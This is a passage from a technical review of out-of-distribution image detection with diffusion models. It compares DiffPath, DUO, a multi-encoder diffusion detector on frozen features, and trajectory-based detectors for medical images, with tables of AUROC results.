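Training on CelebA again made faces easy to recognise. This probably explains DiffPath's perfect score on CelebA vs CIFAR-10 better than the resizing artefact does, because Heng and colleagues obtained 0.998 with their own CelebA model, which needed no enlarged images. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, DiffPath scored 0.887 against CelebA, the best of all 13 detectors, while DUO scored 0.544. Because of this pair, DiffPath had the highest average for CIFAR-100, 0.695 compared with DUO's 0.680.

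Reusing a model is therefore much less accurate than DUO, but only slightly less accurate than DDPM-OOD. DiffPath takes 0.29 seconds per image, less than a tenth of DDPM-OOD's time. Other measurements, such as the internal features that CFS compares, may transfer better between datasets.

### Small diffusion models on frozen features

One compromise is to keep a large general-purpose encoder fixed and train a small diffusion model on its features for each ID dataset. The feature-reconstruction detector by Yang and colleagues does this. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) uses three encoders and scores images by likelihood instead of reconstruction error.

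The CLIP encoder, which learned to match images with captions, turns an image into 512 numbers. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, turns it into 768, and the classifier ResNet-50 turns it into 2,048. Bhuyan trains two diffusion models for each of these three encoders, one on the raw features and one on standardised features, so each ID dataset needs six models.

The detector converts each likelihood into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images with a lower likelihood. It takes the smaller of each encoder's two p-values and recalibrates it on ID images. The final score is the smallest of the three encoders' recalibrated values. If these are 0.40, 0.01 and 0.30, the final score is 0.01. If the three values were independent, the smallest would fall below 0.017 for 5% of ID images, so at that false-alarm rate the detector would flag this image. In practice the values are partly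 correlated, and Bhuyan sets the threshold from the final scores of held-out images.

Taking the minimum makes sense because each encoder misses some kinds of change. The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 pictures with added faults such as blur and noise.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion on CLIP features | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
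| Diffusion on DINOv2 features | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| Diffusion on ResNet-50 features | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three encoders combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| Nearest neighbours in DINOv2 features | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |

The combined detector is much better at near-OOD detection than detectors that work on pixels. It scored 0.942 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and 0.892 with the two datasets swapped, compared with 0.876 and 0.657 for DUO. It scored lower, 0.806, on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN. It scored at least 0.999 against textures and faces, though enlarging the CIFAR images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels may have made those tests easier.

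Most of this accuracy seems to come from the pretrained encoders. The detector in the last row of the table uses no diffusion model and measures how far an image's DINOv2 features are from those of its nearest ID images. It does better on all three tests than diffusion on the same features, and it needs no training. The combined detector's advantage is that it does not fail badly on any of the three tests. Bhuyan did not combine nearest-neighbour distances from the three encoders in the same way, so it is unclear whether the diffusion models are necessary.

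The six models have 285 million parameters in total, but training them takes relatively little compute. They have no convolutions, so an evaluation uses each parameter about once, while a convolutional network applies the same parameters at many positions in the image. The encoders also need to process the training images only once if the features are stored. A new ID dataset still requires six new models and enough ID images to train them.

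### Medical images

Heng and colleagues warn that models of natural images may not suit specialised uses such as medicine, and suggest adding images from the field to the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a detector similar to DiffPath. The detector takes five steps towards noise, combines the size and rate of change of the estimated noise into one number, and fits a density to that number on held-out ID images.

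One test used microscope images of blood cells, with some cell types as ID data and the rest as OOD data. The researchers kept the detector the same and changed the diffusion model's training images.

| Diffusion model trained on | AUROC on blood cells |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.597 |
| The ID blood cells | 0.886 |
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 0.896 |
| Several colour medical datasets together | 0.775 |

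The natural-image model was barely better than chance, and on chest X-rays it scored 0.456, compared with 0.868 for the best medical model. However, a model trained on about 90,000 images of tissue slides worked as well for blood cells as a model trained on blood cells. When the researchers trained on blood cells alone, they needed about 10,000 images to approach the same result, so a model trained on another dataset is most useful to a hospital with few images of its own.

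Pooling datasets made detection worse. Varied training data had also made it worse for two of the three robots in SCOPED. The detector relies on differences between paths, and Abdi and colleagues suggest that mixing dissimilar images reduces those differences. They recommend a base model trained on a large set of similar images from the same field.

Retraining still had an advantage when the OOD images were very different from the ID data. The researchers compared retrained models with two shared ones, one for colour and one for greyscale images, on six medical datasets. On near-OOD images, which came from omitted classes of the same dataset, the shared models averaged 0.833 and the retrained ones 0.778. On images from other datasets, the shared models averaged 0.937 and the retrained ones 0.983. A reconstruction detector using a diffusion model trained on healthy images averaged 0.758 and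 0.774 on the same two tasks. It took 940 milliseconds per image, compared with 55 for the new detector. However, reconstruction can map where an image differs from normal, which a density fitted to one number per image cannot do.
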